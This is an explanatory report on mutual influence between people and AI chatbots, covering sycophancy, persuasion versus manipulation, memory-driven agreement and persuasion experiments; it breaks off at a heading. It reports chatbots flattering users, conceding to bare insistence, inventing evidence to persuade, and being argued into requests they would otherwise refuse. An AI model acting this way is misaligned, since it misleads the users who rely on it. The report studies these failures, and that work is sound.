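# Mutual Influence Between People and AI Systems: Trust, Persuasion and Feedback Loops

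## Influence, persuasion and manipulation between people and models

In mutual influence between people and AI systems, people change what a model writes, and the model's writing changes what people believe or do. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Influence in either direction can do good, since a user can correct a chatbot and a chatbot can inform a user. The worry is that a person's mistaken belief can shape the reply, which then strengthens the belief.

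A person and a chatbot can influence each other in the same conversation. In an invented example, a manager asks a chatbot whether a four-day working week raises productivity. The chatbot answers that the evidence is mixed, because most trials were short and the firms had volunteered. The manager replies that output at her own company went up after it dropped Fridays, and that she is quite sure the idea works. The chatbot then says that she is right and the evidence is strong, and adds that shorter weeks also reduce sick leave, which she had never thought about. She ends the conversation more convinced than when she started and decides to argue for the policy at the next board meeting.

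Influence is any change that one party causes, intentionally or not, in the other's beliefs, statements or behaviour. It happened twice here. The chatbot went from "mixed" to "strong" after a single anecdote, a much bigger change than one company's figures can justify. The excess is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. The chatbot's remark about sick leave counts as persuasion if she could have checked and rejected it. But some of her new confidence is less justified, because it came from the chatbot repeating her own opinion as if it were a second one. This is a small feedback loop, in which each party's output changes the other's next output.

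### Context, memory and training

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) explains that a model's answer to a factual question depends on the knowledge in its parameters and the information in its context. The parameters are the billions of numbers that training has fixed. The context is all the text the model has to work from, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any search results and the model's own earlier replies. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, selects one, appends it and starts again. The manager's messages don't change the parameters. Her claim about Fridays becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply, and the chatbot's own concession becomes part of the context for everything it writes afterwards.

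Shapira and colleagues call the resulting revision of answers in-context updating. Most of this updating is useful because it lets a model take in a missing fact or correct an outdated one. They describe deference to a user's false belief as a failure of this process, in which the model gives a bare assertion more weight than its evidence justifies.

Ordinarily the context disappears when the conversation ends. Memory features save notes about the user or search old chats, then add this information to the context of later conversations. The mechanism is the same as before, except that the user may have supplied the text weeks ago and forgotten it. Memory is one means of personalization, which is giving a model information about a user so that it adapts its answers to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) points out that personalization might make a model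 argue more effectively or give in more readily.

Training sets a chatbot's parameters, and an important stage of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several candidate replies to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well with the reward model. Raters' approval is an imperfect guide to whether a reply is true and useful. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that, without other constraints, a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any available means. They discuss the authoritative tone of wrong answers as a possible symptom, since that tone may have fooled raters into approving them.

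### What it means for a model to change its mind

Researchers can score only what a model puts out, so nobody can directly check whether the manager convinced the chatbot. It is safer to talk about model stance, which is the position a model's output expresses when someone asks for it or scores it. The term doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs.

Even stance takes some care to measure. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers without any outside influence. Shapira and colleagues compared a neutral version of each question with a version that added a claim in favour of a particular wrong answer. In part of their work, they measured both the share of answers that flipped and the change in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the suggested answer. If *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.40 while another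 answer stays ahead, the log-odds rise by about 1.8, but a count of flips would miss the change because the final answer is the same.

In work published in October 2026, the same researchers tested whether models tell the user one thing and everyone else another, as a person giving in to a stubborn friend might. They used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would, and checked separately that the models understood the difference. The user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model knows better and is humouring the user, but the test covered only multiple-choice factual questions and leaves open whether "knowing better" is a good description of a model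 at all.

### Where persuasion ends

Persuasion is influence through reasons or evidence that the other party can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Coercion takes away a person's options without interfering with their judgement.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead uses persuasion as the umbrella term for any influence directed at belief or behaviour, and manipulation for a harmful kind of it. Its measure of "persuasive efficacy" therefore counts people who changed their beliefs or behaviour, whether in response to good arguments or tricks. The study also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On this view, bypassing someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if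 the attempt fails or happens to do some good. In the study's experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation. A popular proposal is that it must be hidden. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this view, and class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives counterexamples of manipulation that its targets can recognise. House-hunters may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies, and customers can see that a company has made its subscription tiring to cancel and still give up. Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if exposure ends manipulation by definition,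 the remedy becomes training victims to spot it, when regulators could be restraining whoever does it.

These objections seem right, and they apply to chatbots. Telling users that they are talking to a machine removes some concealment, but it doesn't stop the machine from guilt-tripping them. The alternative theories are also incomplete. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Trickery theories account for gaslighting but not nagging, and pressure theories account for nagging but not a well-placed lie.

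Sycophancy is classified separately because the term describes what shapes a model's output, regardless of its effect on the user. Dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe it as insincere praise for powerful people, usually for gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition, but they disagree about which behaviour counts. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), measures range from agreement with false claims to endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which agreement is sycophantic only if the user's claim is wrong and the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. The second condition excludes cases where the model agrees because it doesn't know the right answer.

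A low sycophancy score can also mislead, because a model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may reject correct information as well. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a credible source far less often (27% compared with 98%), including when the source was correct.

An agreeable manner does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) separates the content of a model's arguments from the way it handles the conversation. Most of the 616 participants in the experiment talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The model was flattering and accommodating in nearly every conversation, but this was not associated with changes of opinion. The model shifted opinions even when it had no assigned stance.

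### Hard cases

Suppose the manager shows the chatbot her speech to the board. It praises the clear opening and the good jokes but doesn't mention that the central figure is wrong. Everything it says is true, but this is still sycophancy, because the evidence called for a warning and the chatbot told her what she hoped to hear. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) supports that reading: AI sycophancy may be factually accurate, it is defined by its orientation towards pleasing the user, and flattery among people often works by leaving out faults. True statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. Whether the chatbot's praise is manipulation depends on what the manager asked for. If she wanted encouragement before going on stage, the praise has not impaired her judgement. If she asked whether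 the speech was ready, a selection of true remarks has led her to a false conclusion, and she could not inspect what the chatbot left out.

A chatbot that misleads people without any aim of its own is harder to classify. Most writers define deception as intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, and theories that treat manipulation as trickery require a similar intention. On these theories, a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. Klenk instead proposes a test based on indifference, under which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. A fraudster, for example, has no special wish to trick people and will use whatever works. Klenk lets "aim" mean function, so the test also covers a recommender system that exists to hold attention, even if nobody at the company chose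 the inflammatory video it served.

If manipulation doesn't require intention, too much may count as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives this danger as the reason relatively few philosophers have dropped the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some halfway positions, including that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. For chatbots, Klenk's test does give a workable distinction. If the claim about sick leave is a chance error, the chatbot has only misinformed the manager. If the chatbot makes the claim in a confident tone that training favoured because raters liked it, whether or not the claims were right, then the tone influences her without regard to reasons. It is fair to call that manipulation, even if no manipulator can be identified.

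Users can also pressure models. The manager, for example, might have got her way by writing "no, it works" six times. Between people this is nagging, which many philosophers count as manipulation. One theory in the encyclopedia's survey explains such pressure as inducing people to act against their own better judgement. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome is overdoing it, but does not seem to be manipulating. A model has no willpower to wear down, so when repetition works, it is because each message adds to the text that conditions the next reply. Since manipulation concerns a person's judgement, the user is influencing the model, not manipulating it, and the fault is in the weight the model gives to her words. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, whatever the truth turns out to be. By that standard, the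 model should update if the sixth message brings new production figures, but not if it only repeats the claim.

### Three timescales

The manager's opinion can reach a model by three routes. The quickest is through the conversation, which takes seconds. The effect is limited to her and ends with the chat unless something saves it. Laboratory experiments are best suited to observing this route. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, for example, conversations lasted at most twelve minutes.

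An AI system's memory can carry a user's opinion from one conversation to the next. Suppose the system has stored a note that a user favours a four-day week. When she asks for a neutral briefing on working hours a month later, the note may tilt the answer towards her own view, which she then mistakes for an independent finding. She can correct this by deleting the note, if she knows it exists and the product lets her.

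People influence models slowly through training. If a user clicks the thumbs-up under a flattering reply, the developer may pool that signal with signals from many other users to train the next version. Her own vote has almost no effect, but the pooled preference affects people who never shared her opinion, and no single user can reverse it. Models also influence people over the same months, since the people who rate next year's model will have spent this year reading the current one's replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats the two slower routes of influence, preference data and personal context, as parts of one account of sycophancy.

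### From ELIZA to two-way studies

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. He reported that users began to attribute understanding and motivation to it, and later wrote that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The ELIZA effect, named after the program, is the tendency to read far more understanding into a program's output than is there. It can persist in people who know how the program works.

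The depth of the illusion is open to dispute. The media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin argues that long sessions with ELIZA usually turned into play. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, and thought they did so to keep the illusion going. The influence was therefore already mutual, even though ELIZA learned nothing, because users steered it towards sensible output and that output affected them.

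Later research mostly examined how models influence people, an approach Jiang and colleagues criticise for treating influence as a "one-way street". A recent example, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), used simulated user responses and found that models tried to persuade, unprompted, in virtually all conversations, mostly with information. Jiang and colleagues instead tracked changes in both people and the chatbot in an experiment with 266 participants on controversial topics. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot moved towards their views.

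## How people change what a model says

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the chatbot always began on the opposite side from the participant. The researchers assigned each of the 266 participants, all American adults, one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal, explained their view in writing and said how confident they were. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers instructed it to disagree strongly with a proposal the participant supported and agree strongly with one the participant opposed.

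The control group only read a statement of the opposing case and could look things up online. A second group debated the chatbot for at least ten minutes. A third debated a personalized version, whose instructions also contained a short description of the participant and their rating, confidence and written opinion. Afterwards the participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers asked the model for its final rating in the same conversation. The table gives the average change from first to last rating, regardless of direction, on a five-point scale.

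| Group | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Control (read a statement) | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjustment for topic, the opinions of people who debated the standard chatbot changed by 0.12 points more than those of the control group, and the opinions of people who debated the personalized one by 0.18 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o's stance moved by 1.20 points more than in the control group, or 1.46 when personalized. On average it ended up closer to neutral without changing sides. The gap between the person and the model narrowed mainly because the model moved in 89 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the person did in 36.

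### What the debate experiment can support

Comparing 0.12 with 1.20 exaggerates the difference between people and the model, because their control groups differed. People in the control group had just read a case against their own view, so 0.12 is what a debate adds to reading, whereas the model in the control group heard no argument. In the standard debates, people moved 0.87 points and the model 1.19, a much smaller difference. Some of the people's movement is probably noise, since ratings vary when the same person gives them twice.

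The model had also been assigned a stance, and its instructions said that it might change that stance if the user raised compelling points, so it was partly following instructions when it softened. Nobody measured GPT-4o's answers on these topics without an assigned side. If its usual answer was somewhere in the middle, a move from "strongly disagree" towards neutral could be a return to that answer that owed little to the participant's arguments. The control group shows only that the model kept its role when nobody replied. A group that chatted with the model without arguing would have helped to separate the effect of persuasion from the model gradually dropping its role.

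The measurement has weaknesses too. The model started at one end of the scale and could only move inwards, whereas many participants could move either way. The model also rated its own stance. When the researchers compared 50 of these ratings with labels from two people and another model, the ratings were an exact match 66% of the time. The paper gives a final sample of 259, but its three groups total 249, and the regressions use those groups. The missing ten people are unlikely to change the conclusions.

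Jiang and colleagues say that personalization amplified the shifts in both people and the model, but they never tested the two chatbots directly against each other. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the model's extra movement is 0.29 points with a standard error of about 0.17, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. People's extra movement is only 0.06 points.

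The paper also concludes that participants noticed much less narrowing of the gap between the model's stance and their own than took place. They rated how similar the two stances were on a nine-point scale at the start and at the end. With the control group's change subtracted, the standard group perceived a narrowing of 29% of the scale, against a measured 44%. But the control group had perceived a narrowing of about one point when there was none. Without the subtraction, the perceived and measured figures are 42% and 44% for the standard chatbot, and 49% and 47% for the personalized one, so the underestimate depends heavily on whether the control group's change is subtracted.

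GPT-4o's assigned stance softened considerably under ordinary argument. It is harder to tell whether it softened for good reasons, because these topics have no agreed answers. The model's stance shifted after 41% of messages that contained a logical argument, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 40% of those with a personal story, although the abstract describes personal stories as the most likely trigger. An automatic classifier assigned these labels, and a human reviewer rejected about half of the ones it gave to a sample of participants' messages.

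### Telling an update from a concession

To find out why a model changes its position, researchers need to vary the strength of the argument and the user's insistence separately. The manager who believes in the four-day week, for example, might offer output figures from twelve firms or only her own hunch, and she might make her case once or six times. Comparing the model's responses across the four combinations shows whether it is updating well, in response to the figures, or yielding to her insistence.

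Bayes' rule makes the standard precise. A message should change the log-odds of a claim by

ln [ P(message if the claim is true) / P(message if the claim is false) ].

Good figures from twelve firms are much more probable if shorter work weeks are effective than if they aren't, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1 and the model should become more confident that they are. A convinced person would repeat her claim whether or not she was right, so the ratio for repetition alone is close to 1 and the model should not change its view.

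A fair test also needs questions that the model gets wrong at first, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would look perfect. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes such a test. The model makes a diagnosis and then receives the same challenge, word for word, for ten turns. The challenger may simply disagree, claim to be a physician or chief physician, or say that other physicians support the conclusion. The researchers count changes from wrong to correct separately from changes from correct to wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction for safety judgements and includes a persuader that reads the whole conversation and adapts to it.

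Doubting an answer also differs from proposing another one. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, for short factual answers, almost all of the effect of a challenge comes from the alternative the user names. Challenges that named no alternative still led models to abandon correct answers, but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. This looks like yielding, because if "Are you sure?" prompted a model to check its work, it should fix some mistakes as well as cause them.

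A user's tone also seems to affect whether a model corrects them. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for fictional users. It counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The average rate was 34% when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 14% when the user sounded open to it. The researchers balanced the messages by subject and tactic, so tone probably explains much of the difference.

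### Challenges over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models to accept false answers over up to four rounds. The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again and recorded the answer, but left this exchange out of the later conversation. This let them detect when a model rejected the false claim in its reply but had changed its answer to the question.

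A model counts as robust on a question if it did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one within the four rounds. Without any special framing, average robustness ranged from 72% for GPT-4o-mini to 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that usually switched in the first round. Models were least robust on medical questions overall. GPT-4o-mini was robust on 84% of the general-knowledge questions but only 43% of the medical ones.

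Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 49% in its 7-billion-parameter version and 33% in a version ten times larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may have had more of the training that makes them agreeable, but they didn't test this. By contrast, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were harder to persuade. None of the six models Huang and colleagues tested is close to the most capable models of late 2026, and the researchers leave open whether their results would hold for those.

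The study's most surprising result was that asking models to state their confidence often made them easier to persuade. Psychologists have found that people resist persuasion better when they are clear about an attitude and sure it is correct, so the researchers asked the models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini lost 19 points on average, and the larger Qwen model did worse in every condition. Two of the weakest models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, mostly improved.

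When a model did change its answer, its stated confidence had usually been falling from one round to the next. Falling confidence might therefore serve as a warning sign, but asking for a confidence score may contribute to the fall. Huang and colleagues suggest three possibilities for further work: stating a score may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise stay hidden, the score may have little to do with the process that produces the answer, or the extra task may interfere.

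A model's response to one challenge is also a poor guide to its response to the next. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) gave four open models two counter-arguments in succession. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often to the first, in 24% of cases. Under the second, it worsened in 32% of cases and had the weakest recovery of the four, while Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered about half the time.

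Persuasion may change a model's answers only shallowly. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader argued for false statements, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). GPT-4o was the hardest to persuade. When the researchers reworded the question after a successful attempt, the listeners gave the false answer less often, and their answers about related facts mostly stayed correct. A person who had come to believe that Roth worked in Paris would say so however the question was worded. This is another reason to describe a model as having a stance rather than a belief.

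The effect can still matter in practice because persuasion can also lead models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, according to earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite.

### Rapport before the argument

An argument can work better when a friendly conversation comes before it. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing two copies of the same model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In one version the copies made small talk for three turns each. In others the researchers inserted a ready-made friendly conversation, or told the listening copy that the two had a long and trusting relationship.

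The persuading copy then challenged the listener's usual answer to a contested question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, or to a comparison of two politicians. The researchers generated each challenge once and reused it word for word in every condition, so any difference between conditions had to come from what preceded the challenge. On the contested questions, the challenge alone changed 36% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. Every way of building trust raised the average persuasion rate significantly, and small talk combined with a description of the relationship generally raised it most.

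It can be reasonable to give more weight to a source that has proved reliable. Here the listener had no track record to go on, only pleasantries or a description of a relationship that had never existed, neither of which was evidence about the moon. The design so isolates one kind of unwarranted influence more cleanly than the debates with people did.

The researchers also gave the models a psychological questionnaire on trust in a partner, but the answers did not reliably show how easily a model could be persuaded. Building rapport made DeepSeek-V3 much easier to persuade, yet barely changed its answers. Across the different ways of building trust, the questionnaire scores had either little correlation with persuadability or a strongly negative one.

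No people took part, so applying the result to human users is an inference, though a fairly modest one, because the listener received the small talk as ordinary user messages, just as it would from a person. Telling the listener that it was talking to another AI had much less effect than describing a relationship.

### Profiles and memories

The Meta study also tested the effect of a stored profile by placing a one-paragraph description of the fictional user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was the same for medium and high stakes.

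A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the presence of personal details alone does not explain the increase in inappropriate agreement. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced such agreement, while one with personal content raised it by about 2 points, even if it came from a different fictional user. When a long conversation separated the matching profile from the question, the increase over no personalization shrank to between 2 and 4 points, so the profile seems to matter most when it comes immediately before the question.

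Real conversation histories produced larger effects in some models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and each made 90 queries on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, giving them no context, a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

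| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy rose by 25 points with the full conversations but did not rise with the memory profile. It rose by 15 points when the researchers supplied unrelated synthetic chats, so at least part of the increase had nothing to do with the user.

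It is odd that a profile summarizing conversations had more effect than the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues point to a possible explanation: the instruction given with the profile told the model to personalize its answer. The model may have treated this as a request to be supportive. In the Meta study, though, a profile of the wrong person had almost no effect, which suggests that the information in the profile matters too. The two studies worded their prompts differently, and neither shows how much each factor contributes.

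Memory can also shift an answer towards the user's views without any flattery. Jain and colleagues had two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, explain political issues with and without the student's history. The explanations moved roughly a quarter to half a point towards the student's views on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer those views accurately. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with memory for a cruder failure, in which the assistant confirms a "memory" that is not in its store because the user speaks as if it were.

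These results give developers a reason to keep user profiles out of some answers, and the Meta researchers suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when the task calls for factual correction. A note about a user's allergies is useful when she asks for a recipe, but an assistant could assess her business plan without a note about how proud she is of it. The size of the problem in everyday use is uncertain because the Meta study used invented users and Jain and colleagues studied only 38 students.

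### Training models to resist bad arguments

Huang and colleagues also tried to make their six models harder to mislead. First they instructed the models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. Then they fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 400 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, teaching it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. They held back another 100 such cases for testing. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

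| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 30.5 |

For GPT-4o-mini, a one-sentence instruction achieved most of what fine-tuning did. For both Llama models, the instruction worked better than fine-tuning in the ordinary test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and the rest may therefore be due as much to the method as to the model. The gains could also be fragile. Mistral 7B's score fell from 79% to 51% when it had to state its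 confidence.

A more serious limitation is that every persuader in this experiment argued for something false. A model that ignored all arguments would have scored 100%, so the 98.6% could reflect good judgement or a resistance to any persuasion. Some models already stubbornly keep their answers when challenged or, like Claude Opus 5, seldom follow even a credible source, and this kind of training might make that worse.

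Training a model to judge when to change its answer would need examples in which the user is sometimes right, with good and bad arguments on both sides. Tests would need the same mixture, with separate scores for how often the model corrects a mistake and how often it gives up a correct answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by Tan and colleagues on helping models distinguish good arguments from misleading ones where a factual answer exists. Contested moral and political questions are harder because there is no answer key to show when the model should have changed its position.

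Better reasoning might help models both resist bad arguments and make good ones. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests models first with disagreement alone and then with fallacious arguments. DeepSeek-V3 resisted the fallacies better than GPT-4 and wrote more logically sound arguments. The paper infers that the two abilities are closely connected. That is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it, since they differ in many other ways.

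## How models change what people think, and who is moved most

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people who debated GPT-4o changed their opinions only slightly more than people who simply read an opposing case. Other experiments have found much bigger shifts, partly because they compare a persuasive conversation with no argument at all and tend to give the model tactics that have worked before.

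### Measuring a change of mind

A typical experiment asks people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, lets them talk to a model, and then asks again. The manager's support for a four-day week might go from 60 to 72. This alone would not show that the chatbot moved her, since her rating might have drifted anyway. Researchers therefore assign other people at random to a control group, which usually chats about something unrelated, and calculate

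effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating in the control group,

with an adjustment for where people started. An effect of 12 points means that the average rating was 12 points higher than it would otherwise have been. It does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect is left.

Average changes in belief can hide very different reactions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half of them barely moved. The rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. The method used to group people will find groups in almost any data, so this does not establish that there are two kinds of people, but it suggests that an average shift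 of 10 points rarely means everyone moved by 10.

Most of these studies call any such shift persuasion, even if the model made up its evidence. This report classes making up evidence as manipulation.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are unusually good at changing minds, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points on average.

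| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their results by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

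The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

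Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had found in earlier experiments that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

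It is uncertain how far these effects carry over to everyday life. In an election experiment reported by The Spokesman-Review, about 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, said a chatbot had won them over to its candidate. But Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. Simon also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Attention is one obstacle, since few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot unless they are paid to.

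### Facts persuade, whether or not they are true

The 2025 experiments tested what makes a model persuasive, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking to a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a proposal in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

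Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later stages of training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Highly persuasive AI is therefore within reach of people who can't afford the largest models.

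The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, though 81% of the models' claims overall were mostly accurate. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points and a 30% rate of inaccurate claims, compared with an average rate of 16%.

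The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model asked for more and more facts may make false claims because it runs short of accurate ones.

The 2026 experiments found a similar pattern. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down ones about 12. This doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the slower models also wrote less and people had more time to think. Style may matter as well. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed people's minds less when it relied on authority. Their sample had only 32 people, but they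 found the same pattern in 750 earlier debates.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The proportion of false claims a partner made had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has little chance to check the evidence, though they can still reject the conclusion.

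### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

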